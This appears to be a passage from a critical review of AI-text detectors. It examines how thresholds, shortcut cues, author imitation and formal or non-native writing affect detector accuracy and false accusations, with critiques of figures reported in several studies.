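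The feature that mattered most on PAN, the diversity of parts of speech, may have the wrong values for COLING. The paper defines it as the entropy of the distribution of parts of speech, and reports an average for human texts of 2.3 in PAN but 12.0 in COLING. The tagging software distinguishes at most about 50 categories, so the entropy can't exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.6. The COLING figure looks more like a count of the different parts of speech in each text. If the transfer tests used these values, the PAN-trained classifiers received a meaningless number for their most important feature, and this error caused part of their failure.

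### A misplaced threshold or a lost signal?

AUROC helps separate these explanations because it depends only on how a detector ranks texts. Suppose that, on a new kind of text, human texts score between 0.60 and 0.80 and machine texts between 0.85 and 0.97. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags every text as machine-generated and its macro-F1 on balanced data is 0.333, yet its AUROC is a perfect 1. Raising the threshold to 0.82 fixes every error. If both classes instead have the same distribution of scores, AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate them.

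*Ghostbuster* (Verma, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a comparison detector that uses only a document's perplexity and learns only where to set the threshold. Its F1 on short stories was 0.841 when it was trained on stories and 0.490 when it was trained on news and student essays. A story's perplexity is the same in both cases, so the detector's ranking can't have got worse, and essentially the whole drop comes from a misplaced threshold.

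Trained detectors can fail in this way too. In *MAGE* (2023), a fine-tuned encoder recognised 99% of machine texts but only 38% of human ones on subjects missing from its training data, although its AUROC was still 0.93. The researchers then chose a new threshold using a tiny sample of labelled texts from the new domains, only four in one case, and the detector recognised 81% of machine texts and 83% of human ones. In another test, they had ChatGPT paraphrase the texts, and AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.75. Adjusting the threshold then made the average result slightly worse, as one would expect when the detector's scores separate human and machine texts less well.

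A comparison of three detectors on news articles shows how badly F1 can mislead. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) collected 1,199 human-written articles and had Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma write 3,597 more from the same headlines. They trained two detectors on HC3 Plus, an extension of HC3, and the third on a more varied collection. All three used a threshold of 0.5.

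| Detector and training data | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, HC3 Plus | 46% | 0.08% | 0.59 | 0.896 |
| RoBERTa, HC3 Plus | 99.7% | 43% | 0.83 | 0.806 |
| RoBERTa, varied collection | 48% | 0.08% | 0.60 | 0.995 |

The detector with the best macro-F1 has the worst AUROC, which means it ranks the texts poorly. Its F1 benefits because three-quarters of the test texts are machine-written. The RoBERTa detector trained on varied data misses half of the machine-written texts, but its scores separate the two classes almost perfectly, so a lower threshold would fix most of its errors.

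No single threshold would suit that detector everywhere, though. Morloher and colleagues found that it flagged 17% of human-written introductions to Wikipedia articles at the same threshold of 0.5, which was too high for news but too low for Wikipedia. AUROC also fell, to 0.908, so the detector was worse at separating human from machine text. The machine texts came from GPT-3 Curie, a different and much older generator, so the change of subject may not be the only cause.

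A detector can achieve a high AUROC by using a shortcut in the test data instead of recognising machine authorship. Morloher and colleagues used SHAP to estimate how much each word influenced the detector in 50 correctly flagged news articles. The most influential words included "if", "interested" and "questions", which fit closing lines that invite readers to get in touch. The prompt had told the models to write as a community reporter for a neighbourhood app, while the human articles were national news. Some of the detector's 0.995 AUROC may therefore reflect the prompt.

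Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, found both kinds of failure in the same family of detectors. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others. These are four of the results:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Machine texts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | MAGE | 0.982 | 80% |
| MAGE | Peer reviews | 0.931 | 53% |
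| MIRAGE | FAID | 0.920 | 4% |
| Peer reviews | MAGE | 0.533 | 3% |

The detector trained only on peer reviews is close to guessing on MAGE, which covers ten kinds of text and 27 generators, and no choice of threshold would make it useful there. A detector trained on MAGE keeps most of its ability to tell human from AI text when tested on peer reviews. The MIRAGE detector ranks the academic texts in FAID well on average, but it gives very high scores to so many human texts that it is useless at a strict threshold. Moving the threshold may therefore not make a detector usable, even if its AUROC is good.

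Shen and colleagues also trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested them on the tenth. The detectors ranked texts well, with an average AUROC of 0.934, but they gave 60% of the human texts a score of at least 0.95. A teacher who read such a score as at least a 95% chance of machine authorship would be badly wrong.

When a detector is in use, nobody has the correct labels needed to find a better threshold. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set thresholds for eight detectors so that each flagged at most 5% of human texts on one benchmark, then applied the same thresholds to another benchmark, where false positive rates ranged from 3.9% to 30.2%. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) similarly keeps one threshold per detector fixed for all new domains and generators. A good evaluation should report both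 results at a fixed threshold, which show how many errors users would face, and AUROC, which shows how many of those errors a better threshold might fix.

Pudasaini and colleagues don't report AUROC for their transfer tests, but another of their experiments offers a clue. They combined their four PAN-trained classifiers into an ensemble and tested it on the texts Verma and colleagues collected for Ghostbuster. The SVM, their best single classifier on PAN, had an average F1 of 0.640 on these texts, compared with 0.946 for the ensemble. On the news articles alone, the ensemble raised F1 from 0.558 to 0.969.

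All four classifiers were trained only on PAN and used the same 30 features, so those features must still have carried a strong signal. The SVM may have had a misplaced threshold or some other fault of its own. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the other three classifiers, so one of them may have done very well alone. The ensemble of COLING-trained classifiers improved less, from 0.786 to 0.871.

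Ghostbuster is also a fairly mild test for detectors trained on PAN, because both collections consist of essays, news and fiction. Verma and colleagues took the Ghostbuster texts labelled "WP" from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for short stories. Pudasaini and colleagues misread the label as Wikipedia and attribute the lower scores on these texts to a neutral, encyclopaedic style, which can't be the right explanation for short stories.

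Pudasaini and colleagues are right that a high score on one collection doesn't show that a detector is valid. But their transfer results don't establish that shortcuts caused the failures, because harder data, a misplaced threshold and perhaps a miscalculated feature could have produced much of the pattern.

### Tense, pronouns and the passive voice

Xia and colleagues looked for differences between training and test texts that go with low accuracy. For each of 80 linguistic features, they measured the gap between human and machine text in the training data and subtracted the gap in the test data:

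Δ = (human − machine, in training) − (human − machine, in testing)

If past-tense verbs make up 6% of the words in the human training texts and 4% in the machine-written ones, but 5% in both classes of the test set, then Δ is two percentage points. Xia and colleagues calculated how closely Δ correlated with accuracy across many pairs of training and test sets.

The clearest results came from changing the generator. The strongest correlation was with the past tense (0.42) for the DeBERTa detectors and with the pronoun "it" (0.39) for detectors built on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama, and Xia and colleagues found that Qwen and Solar are similar on these two features and differ from Llama.

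For each type of detector, at least 15 of the 80 features tested remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. But a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. The leading features also differed between the two types of detector, even though both were trained on the same texts.

When the source of the text changed, the passive voice had a correlation of about 0.3, and no correlation was statistically significant after the correction. That may partly be because this test had only 112 pairs of training and test sets, compared with 196 for the change of generator. The measure could also miss some effects because it gives opposite signs to shifts in opposite directions. If a detector's performance drops equally whether the gap in past-tense verbs grows or shrinks, the two effects can cancel out.

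### When a known cue disappears

The line breaks in the arXiv abstracts allow a more direct test, because researchers know what the cue is and which benchmarks lack it. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa detectors on the raw arXiv subsets, and the detectors were nearly perfect on other abstracts from the same subset. On each of four benchmarks without the cue, the detectors' macro-F1 was 0.333, the score for giving every text the same label.

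A detector that only checked for line breaks would behave this way, and the result is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop in F1. But it doesn't show that RoBERTa had learned nothing from the words. Macro-F1 would also be 0.333 if every text scored above the threshold but the machine texts scored a little higher. An AUROC would show whether they did, but Voznyuk and Grabovoy don't report one. They report that RoBERTa transferred much better after training on normalized text, so the words contained a usable signal.

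A detector that ignores line breaks doesn't necessarily transfer better to new sources. Averaged over all ten training subsets, RoBERTa scored 0.981 on text from the same source and 0.662 on text from other sources. DeBERTa, whose tokenizer discards line breaks, scored 0.878 and 0.649. RoBERTa's gap is larger mainly because it scored higher on text from the same source. The two scored almost the same on text from other sources, so something besides line breaks must be limiting DeBERTa's performance there.

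Voznyuk and Grabovoy's other measurements did not reliably predict these failures without the transfer tests. They compared these measurements with each subset's gap between familiar and unfamiliar text. If shortcuts drove the gap, the correlations should have been positive, but all were negative and none was statistically significant. The rank correlation was −0.16 for the surface probe, as already mentioned, −0.24 for formatting alone, and −0.33 for the HC3 detector's net ARS.

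With only ten subsets, a correlation would need to be around 0.65 to stand out from chance, so these results rule out little more than a very close relationship. There are also two reasons to expect a weak one. First, six of the subsets descend from M4, so a detector that learns to count line breaks on one arXiv subset can do well on another with the same cue, which partly hides its sharp drop in performance elsewhere. Second, the ARS describes the public HC3 detector, while the gap describes detectors that Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained themselves. A probe can show that a benchmark is easy to exploit, but a university or journal still has to test a detector on the kind of writing it will receive, including plenty of human writing.

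## Can a real difference between human and machine style reverse?

A detector that counts line breaks fails on text without them. A worse failure occurs when a difference in style persists but reverses direction. Training-free detectors depend on the direction staying the same. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) writes this requirement as E[f(x_LLM)] > E[f(x_Human)], meaning that machine texts must get higher scores *f* than human texts on average. Gao and colleagues found that the order often reverses when a language model imitates a particular author.

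### Imitations of novelists and bloggers

Gao and colleagues built a benchmark called StyloBench, with a literary part and a blog part. The human texts in the literary part are passages by Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Fyodor Dostoyevsky, Plato, Bernard Shaw, Jonathan Swift and Mark Twain, taken from the free online library Project Gutenberg. For each author, the researchers kept 1,000 passages of 512 tokens for testing and used up to 3,000 others to train the imitators.

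The models used to imitate authors were Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, all fairly small base models. A base model is trained only to continue text, whereas an instruction-tuned model, such as a chatbot, is also trained to follow requests. Gao and colleagues trained each model further on an author's work, gave it the first 30 tokens of every test passage, and had it write the rest.

The blog part uses 1,000 posts from a collection gathered in 2004, and four much larger models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B. The models got no extra training. Each prompt contained the first 30 tokens of the target post, one to three other posts by the same blogger, and an instruction to copy the blogger's tone and style. In one human post, the blogger is afraid to leave a familiar life and prays about it. Qwen2.5-72B starts from the same opening and describes holding back tears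 during a church service.

Gao and colleagues ran seven training-free detectors on StyloBench and on the English part of M4, which served as ordinary machine text. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, did all the scoring. Besides the familiar detectors, they included LRR, the ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank, and Lastde, which Xu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* (2024). Lastde combines log-likelihood with a measure of how the word probabilities rise and fall through a passage. These are some of the AUROCs:

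| Detector | ChatGPT, M4 | Qwen2.5-72B, blogs | Claude 4, blogs | GPT-4o, blogs | Llama 3.1, books | Phi-4, books | Qwen3-4B, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.846 | 0.576 | 0.332 | 0.185 | 0.087 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.938 | 0.953 | 0.723 | 0.417 | 0.366 | 0.309 | 0.092 |
| LRR | 0.961 | 0.949 | 0.672 | 0.203 | 0.457 | 0.406 | 0.194 |
| Lastde | 0.975 | 0.927 | 0.686 | 0.067 | 0.699 | 0.657 | 0.626 |
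| Entropy | 0.264 | 0.130 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.762 |

Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC falls from 0.990 on ChatGPT's text to 0.087 on Qwen3-4B's literary imitations. It still separates the imitations from human writing very well, but it usually gives the human text the higher score. Treating high scores as a sign of human writing would give an AUROC of 0.913. Moving the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking, and a user with a single text can't tell whether to swap the labels.

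Gao and colleagues count high entropy as a sign of machine writing, but the machine texts in M4 mostly have lower entropy than the human ones. The entropy detector therefore starts out backwards, scoring 0.264 on ChatGPT's text. Its rise to 0.762 reflects the same reversal in the difference between human and machine text, rather than an improvement in the detector.

Lastde averages 0.699 on Llama's imitations, but it scores only 0.15 for Austen and between 0.73 and 0.87 for the other six authors. Log-likelihood also scores lowest for Austen with all three generators, falling to 0.017 with Qwen3-4B.

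### Finding the direction that reverses

Gao and colleagues asked whether a single feature of the text explained these reversals. Their general collection contained 150 human and 150 machine news texts, and their personalised collection contained 150 Austen passages and 150 imitations by Phi-4. They ran each text through GPT-2 and recorded the activations at its last token, a long list of numbers from inside the network. A feature is a direction *w* in the space of those numbers, and a text's value on the feature is its projection onto *w*.

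Take one machine text and one human text from each collection. Let v_G be the machine text's activations minus the human text's in the general collection, and v_S the same difference in the personalised collection. The projection wᵀv_G measures how far the machine text lies above the human text on the feature. If the feature reverses, wᵀv_G and wᵀv_S have opposite signs, so their product is negative:

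q(w) = (wᵀv_G)(wᵀv_S) = wᵀ(v_G v_Sᵀ)w

The matrix in the middle is usually not symmetric. But *q* is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, and one can replace the matrix with the average of itself and its transpose without changing *q*:

A = ½(v_G v_Sᵀ + v_S v_Gᵀ)

Gao and colleagues add up these matrices over many sets of four texts and look for the *w* of length 1 that makes wᵀAw as small as possible. Without the limit on length, a longer *w* would always give a more negative answer. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it only stretches or flips, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. For any *w* of length 1, wᵀAw is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how closely *w* lines up with each eigenvector. The average is lowest when all the weight falls on the smallest eigenvalue, so the answer, w*, is the eigenvector with that eigenvalue.

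Suppose, for example, that v_G = (1, 1) and v_S = (1, −1). Then v_G v_Sᵀ has rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), and its transpose has rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their average, *A*, has 1 and −1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is −1, with eigenvector (0, 1), which points along the second coordinate. On that coordinate, the machine text is one unit above the human text in the general collection and one unit below it in the personalised one. On the first coordinate, the machine text is one unit above the human text in both collections.

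However, finding such a direction proves very little. For a single set of four texts, the smallest eigenvalue is ½(v_G·v_S − |v_G||v_S|), which is negative unless v_G and v_S point in the same direction. The method would therefore find a reversed feature in almost any two collections, including two on which every detector works well.

A feature can also reverse simply because machine text imitates both kinds of human writing imperfectly. Gao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the general human texts from the personalised ones and found that machine texts fell between the two. Machine news was less typical of news than human news was, and the imitations of Austen were less typical of her style than her own novels were. Suppose human news sits at 0 on a scale and Austen at 10, with the machine versions at 2 and 8. Machine text is then above human text in news and below it in the novels.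 The direction w* was close to the one this classifier had learned.

So the evidence has to come from the detectors. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between human and machine text along w* in 45 combinations of generator and source, and compared it with each detector's AUROC. The rank correlation was below −0.77 for six detectors and about +0.6 for entropy. The signs are arbitrary, since −w* is an equally good solution, but the difference in sign between entropy and the other detectors is meaningful. The 45 combinations mix M4 with StyloBench, so any measure that differs between those two collections could produce a similar pattern. The correlations were weaker within M4 alone.

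An experiment with scrambled text shows more convincingly that the detectors respond to something that varies along w*. Gao and colleagues shuffled the tokens of their texts into nonsense, sorted the results by their position along w*, and had each detector separate the top from the bottom. The Entropy detector averaged below 0.4, and the other six averaged above 0.6. Every detector stayed near 0.5 when the researchers split the texts at random, and between 0.4 and 0.6 when they sorted the texts along a direction perpendicular to w*.

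Gao and colleagues think this difference is partly one of variety. They represented each token as a point and estimated how many dimensions the cloud of points fills, a number that is higher for more varied text. In the news collection, it was 10.0 for human text and 6.6 for machine text, but it was 12.0 for Austen and 13.1 for Phi-4's imitations of her. A similar measure on whole sentences also reversed, with human text scoring higher in the news collection (5.3 against 3.3) and lower in the novels (4.4 against 5.4). Many detectors rely on human text being more varied than machine text, which was not the case for these novels. However, this comparison covers only one author and one imitator, and Austen's results were the most extreme of the authors studied.

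### Predicting which detectors will fail

StyloCheck is a test that Gao and colleagues designed to predict, without any imitations, how a detector's performance will change on them. It works as follows:

1. Take one general and one personalised human text.
2. Shuffle the tokens of each to make 800 variants, ranging from nearly the original order to nearly the reverse.
3. Pool the variants, label the 50 with the highest values on w* "machine" and the 50 with the lowest values "human", and discard the rest.
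4. Run the detector on these 100 texts and compute its AUROC.

No language model wrote any of the 100 texts, so the labels are artificial. An AUROC well above 0.5 means the detector follows the reversed feature and should get worse on imitations. If the AUROC is well below 0.5, the detector should appear to improve, and if it is near 0.5, performance should change little.

Gao and colleagues made 100 of these small datasets. In each of 100 runs, they picked five at random, averaged each detector's AUROC, and correlated the averages with the detectors' actual changes between M4 and the literary texts. The correlation was above 0.5 in 90% of runs and above 0.7 in 78%. (The paper's abstract gives a more flattering 85%.)

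StyloCheck correctly predicted the direction of the change for all seven detectors, with entropy below 0.5 and the other six above it. The correlations are much weaker evidence that it can predict the size of a change. On the paper's averages, entropy gained about 26 points of AUROC between M4 and the literary texts, while the other six lost between 26 and 64. A rule that gave entropy one value and the other six another would have a correlation of about 0.92 with these changes, even though it doesn't distinguish among the six. The 100 runs also reuse the same seven detectors, so they are not 100 separate confirmations.

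Another doubt is that the two groups of 50 may differ mainly in how scrambled their word order is, since a text's value on w* changes steadily with more shuffling. Scrambled text is hard to predict, and nearly all these detectors are designed to measure predictability, so StyloCheck may be detecting little more than predictability.

### Is imitation really the cause?

Gao and colleagues argue that the unfamiliarity of classic novels doesn't explain these reversals. Detectors often do worse on unfamiliar text, but according to the paper, ordinary changes of subject don't produce reversals like these. Across the sources and generators in M4, 25 of 140 AUROCs were below 0.5, compared with 93 of 147 on the literary imitations.

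The reply is stronger if entropy is excluded. Entropy accounts for 15 of the 25 low scores in M4, where it is backwards from the start. Without it, 10 of 120 scores are below 0.5 in M4, compared with 90 of 126 on the literary texts. The ten low scores in M4 still show that a strong reversal doesn't require imitation. Log-likelihood scored 0.22 on scientific abstracts by text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, but 0.89 on ChatGPT's versions of abstracts from the same source.

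However, the reply doesn't address another possible explanation, the kind of generator. The machine texts in M4 come mostly from instruction-tuned models, while the literary imitations come from small base models with further training. This difference could matter a lot, since Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram rated text from base models as far more human than text that instruction-tuned models had written from the same openings.

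Using a base model makes detection harder but rarely reverses the result, and can't by itself explain scores around 0.1. In an earlier experiment, Xu, Wang and colleagues also scored texts with GPT-J and started each machine text from 30 human tokens. But their base models had not been trained on particular authors, and continued news articles, stories and Reddit posts. Leaving out Llama 3, which was easy to detect, Fast-DetectGPT averaged between 0.78 and 0.90 on the base models, and log-likelihood between 0.62 and 0.74. A few individual scores were below 0.5, the lowest being 0.39 for log-likelihood on news by BLOOM.

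The extra training is a better candidate, and it needn't involve a famous author. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that GPTZero's accuracy fell to chance after the generators were fine-tuned on social media posts. The signal was lost rather than reversed, but the result suggests that training a model on any narrow body of human writing removes much of what detectors look for.

*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) shows that changing generation settings can also lower a detector's AUROC from nearly perfect to nearly zero, without any imitation. Reversals also occur in news, which has no famous style to copy. In *DetectZoo* (2026), log-likelihood scored 0.30 on news by Qwen2-7B and 0.43 on news by GPT-4o, though Fast-DetectGPT stayed above 0.5 for both.

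The blogs are the best evidence that imitation has an effect separate from the kind of generator, since instruction-tuned models wrote them from a prompt alone, but the results are mixed. Detectors did as well on Qwen2.5-72B's imitations as on ordinary ChatGPT text, and somewhat worse on those by the two Claude models. Only GPT-4o's imitations produced clear reversals, and not for every detector. Lastde's average fell to 0.067, the lowest in the study, while Fast-DetectGPT still did slightly better than guessing. Prompted imitation can evidently reverse some statistics for some models, but one can't tell how much of this was due to the imitation without blog posts that the same models wrote with no examples to copy.

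The human passages may also be unusual. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes Project Gutenberg books, so its training data probably included many of the human test passages. That would make them easier for GPT-J to predict, and a training-free detector would tend to score them as machine text regardless of the imitations' quality. Austen's few, widely copied novels fit this explanation, although Dickens and Twain are also well known and their results are less extreme.

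The literary reversal is real and very large, but its cause is not settled. A fairly inexpensive experiment would help identify it. The same three base models could continue the same openings without any training on the author, and continue news articles after similar training on news. If only the author-trained models reversed the scores, and a scoring model that had never seen the novels gave the same result, imitation would be the likely cause.

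### Trained detectors

Detectors trained on labelled examples mostly fell toward chance on StyloBench instead of reversing. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on M4, where it scored 0.999, but it averaged only 0.53 on the literary imitations and 0.65 on the blogs. Its lowest score for any author was 0.35, on Llama's imitations of Austen, a milder reversal than Fast-DetectGPT's 0.08 on the same texts. Gao and colleagues suggest that trained detectors use a wider range of features, so one reversed feature lowers their scores less.

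They also tested DeTeCtive, a published detector trained on M4, but their figures for it conflict. The summary gives an average of 0.54 on the literary texts, while the results for each author average about 0.69, though neither figure is a reversal.

Trained detectors can also rank human and machine text the wrong way round. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.292 for a ready-made RoBERTa detector on Kazakh text, in a test that didn't involve imitating authors.

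When Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the literary texts, its score on new ones rose to 0.9996, so real Austen and imitation Austen differ in ways that a detector can learn. But the same detector scored only 0.71 on M4 and 0.68 on the blogs, so what it learned did not transfer well to other datasets. Training on M4 and the literary texts together gave scores above 0.999 on both, but only 0.72 on the blogs.

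## Do shortcuts explain why some human writers are wrongly flagged?

A misleading cue can also count against people whose style a detector associates with machines. In an NPR report of 31 October, *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, Johnston (2026) describes editors who screen submissions with imperfect detectors, and writers who say they were falsely accused and don't know what triggered the result. Some writers fear losing their reputation or a job before they can prove the detector wrong. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* points out that proving one's own authorship is harder than disputing someone else's.

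Simple vocabulary, regular sentences and a formal structure tend to make a text more predictable, so many training-free detectors score it as more machine-like. A trained detector can learn the same association if few of the human texts in its training data have these features, much as the COLING classifier flagged people who wrote a single paragraph.

Suppose 80% of machine texts use simple vocabulary, compared with 10% of texts by native speakers and 60% of texts by language learners. A detector that flags simple vocabulary will wrongly flag 10% of the native speakers' texts and 60% of the learners' texts. If learners wrote only 5% of the human texts in a test, the overall false positive rate would be 12.5% (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60%), which gives little indication of how often learners are wrongly flagged. Simple vocabulary is a shortcut here because it separates machine text from native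 speakers' writing but barely separates it from learners' writing.

### The TOEFL essays of 2023

The best-known evidence that detectors wrongly flag some human writers comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. In March 2023 they tested seven public detectors (Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, OpenAI's, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT) on two sets of human-written essays. One set was 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational forum, and the other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

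Those 18 essays were more predictable to a language model than the rest, so Liang and colleagues suspected that limited vocabulary was the cause. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

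The edit to the TOEFL essays is better evidence than the edit to the American ones. ChatGPT had rewritten part of every essay, so the detectors may have been partly right to flag the simplified American essays. But ChatGPT's involvement should have made the TOEFL essays look more like machine text, and the detectors flagged far fewer of them after the edit, so they must have been responding to style. It is less clear whether vocabulary alone was responsible, because ChatGPT may also have corrected grammar or rearranged sentences.

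The same weakness helps people who cheat avoid detection. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays, and the detectors flagged up to 100% of them. After they asked ChatGPT to add literary language, the detectors flagged at most 13%.

The comparison between the two groups of writers is weaker evidence than the edits, because the groups differ in age and task as well as native language. An exam essay answers a set question, often with a structure the writer has practised. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* argues that rigid tasks and editorial rules can make human writing more like what people expect from machines. Its own experiment used machine-written Russian texts and kept the model and task fixed. Changing only the wording of the task shifted all four scores tested, lowering three and raising one. So some of the gap between the TOEFL essays and the American ones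 could come from the exam.

Most of the seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested relied on GPT-2, which was then four years old. People still cite the result as if it described current detectors. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), for example, uses it to argue that detection is discriminatory.

### Later tests found a less consistent pattern

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech. They used 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years and 450 by native-speaking school pupils. They tested three detectors: a simple word-frequency classifier (naive Bayes), RobeCzech (a Czech relative of RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned), and the commercial detector Plagramme. They ran Plagramme on 100 essays from each group and on Liang's English essays. The table shows false positive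 rates.

| Detector and essays | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, Czech | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| RobeCzech, Czech | 47.6% | 28.4% |
| RobeCzech with random noise added, Czech | 32.6% | 37.7% |
| Plagramme, Czech | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Plagramme, Liang's English essays | 23.1% | 0.0% |

An invisible character made the RobeCzech detector seem biased against non-native writers, whose false positive rate was 19 points higher than that of native writers. The native pupils' files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but have a different code. When Al Ali and colleagues replaced them with ordinary spaces, the false positive rate for native writers doubled to 57.6%, higher than the rate for non-native writers. The character never appeared in the training data, so the researchers suspect the detector had learned to treat rare tokens in general as a sign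 of human writing. They therefore added random characters and spacing to the texts during training and testing, and the gap reversed.

Second-language writing is not always more predictable to a language model than native writing. It was in Liang's English essays, but the non-native Czech essays were less predictable than the native ones. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, while grammatical errors make it less so. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that errors matter more in Czech because its word forms are more complicated.

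They conclude that none of their detectors was systematically biased against non-native Czech writers, though with only 100 essays per group, Plagramme could still have a bias of a few points. In English, Plagramme flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the 88 American ones. That is still a large gap, although 23% is a big improvement on 2023, when the best of Liang's seven detectors flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. Plagramme's scores on these essays had almost no correlation with how predictable the text was, so something else must explain most of the gap.

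Formal writing may be more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-native writing. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) compares ten groups of human texts, with each detector's threshold set to catch 90% of machine text. The detectors wrongly flagged academic prose and formal essays by native speakers the most, and dialect and non-native writing the least. With the threshold set to flag 5% of informal human writing instead, the four strongest of eight detectors, including fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa and RoBERTa, flagged between 71% and 98% of the formal native essays. The other four flagged between 2% and 12%.

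*BAID* (2025) tests four open detectors. The clearest gaps are in recall on dialect and informal English. If recall has its usual meaning here, the detectors missed machine text in those styles, which is unfair in a different way from wrongly flagging the people who write in them.

### Academic abstracts, old and new

The newest commercial detectors raise a different problem, because it's no longer clear which recent texts were written by humans. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and the rest from 2023–2025. They ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, with a threshold of 0.5, on the originals and on three rewrites of each by Gemini 3 Flash.

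Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older originals. On the newer ones, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, with large differences between fields:

| Field, 2023–2025 originals | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% |

Karr and colleagues call these flag rates rather than false positive rates, because some of the authors may have used a chatbot. The detectors flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which suggests that the usual style of theology doesn't trigger them. Either recent theologians use chatbots more than chemists do, or the style of human writing in the field has changed. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates of chatbot use in biomedical abstracts are well above 15% for 2024 and 2025, so most of these flags could be correct.

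The study also looked for features associated with high scores. Words of ten or more letters and words from the Academic Word List, a standard list of scholarly vocabulary, both had correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 with the two detectors' scores on the newer texts. Numbers had a weak negative correlation. These correlations alone do not show that academic vocabulary caused the higher scores.

The data don't support that. Gemini had rewritten three-quarters of the texts in this analysis, so if Gemini uses more long words than people do, the correlation would appear even with a perfect detector. The correlations were almost as strong in the 2013–2015 collection (0.26 to 0.36), where the detectors didn't wrongly flag any human writing. Karr and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't analyse unmodified human writing separately, yet describe detector errors as "structured, not random".

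### Two readings of a light edit

For one of the rewrites, the prompt gave Gemini only the abstract and asked it to make the text "sound better and more human-like". Pangram flagged 80% of these rewrites for the newer abstracts and 64% for the older ones. GPTZero flagged 49% and 38%, respectively.

Pangram flagged 80% of the newer Gemini rewrites, and Karr and colleagues interpret this result in two ways. The flags are correct if a rewrite counts as machine text, but if it counts as the author's own work with some polishing, then an author who had this kind of help has an 80% chance of being flagged. Karr and colleagues warn against calling that 80% a false positive rate, because it doesn't come from tests on unaided human writing.

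The right reading depends on the institution's rules. A university that bans all use of chatbots would want Pangram to flag these texts, while one that allows help with wording would not. The prompt asked for a rewrite and required some changes, so the result is weak evidence of how Pangram treats texts in which only the grammar was corrected. Karr and colleagues concede this, though elsewhere they call the edits "guideline-compliant".

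Deliberate attempts to hide the use of AI avoided detection more often. After the commercial program Undetectable AI reworked three kinds of rewrites by Gemini, each detector missed more than 96% of them.

### What an edit can show

A feature can correlate with false flags even if the detector doesn't use it. For example, long words might often appear in formally structured sentences, and the detector might respond only to the structure. As with formatting, changing one feature and leaving the rest of the text alone can show whether the detector uses it.

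To test whether a detector relies on word length, a researcher could take texts known to be written by humans and replace long words with shorter synonyms from a fixed list, without using a chatbot. A placebo copy of each text would get the same number of substitutions with no change in word length. Shorter words also tend to be more common, so the two sets of substitutes should be equally common. If the scores fall more for the copies with shorter words than for the placebo copies, the detector probably uses word length. The non-breaking-space test comes close to this level of control, since it changed one character and none of the words.

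Undetectable AI reduced the share of long and academic words in the abstracts, and bigger reductions went with bigger drops in the detectors' scores. But it also made the abstracts about 27% longer and lengthened their sentences, so we can't tell which change lowered the scores.

In the largest edit test, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native English writers before and after professional human editing. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the authors. Wordvice forbids its editors to use AI for rewriting but allows them to use it to catch mechanical errors.

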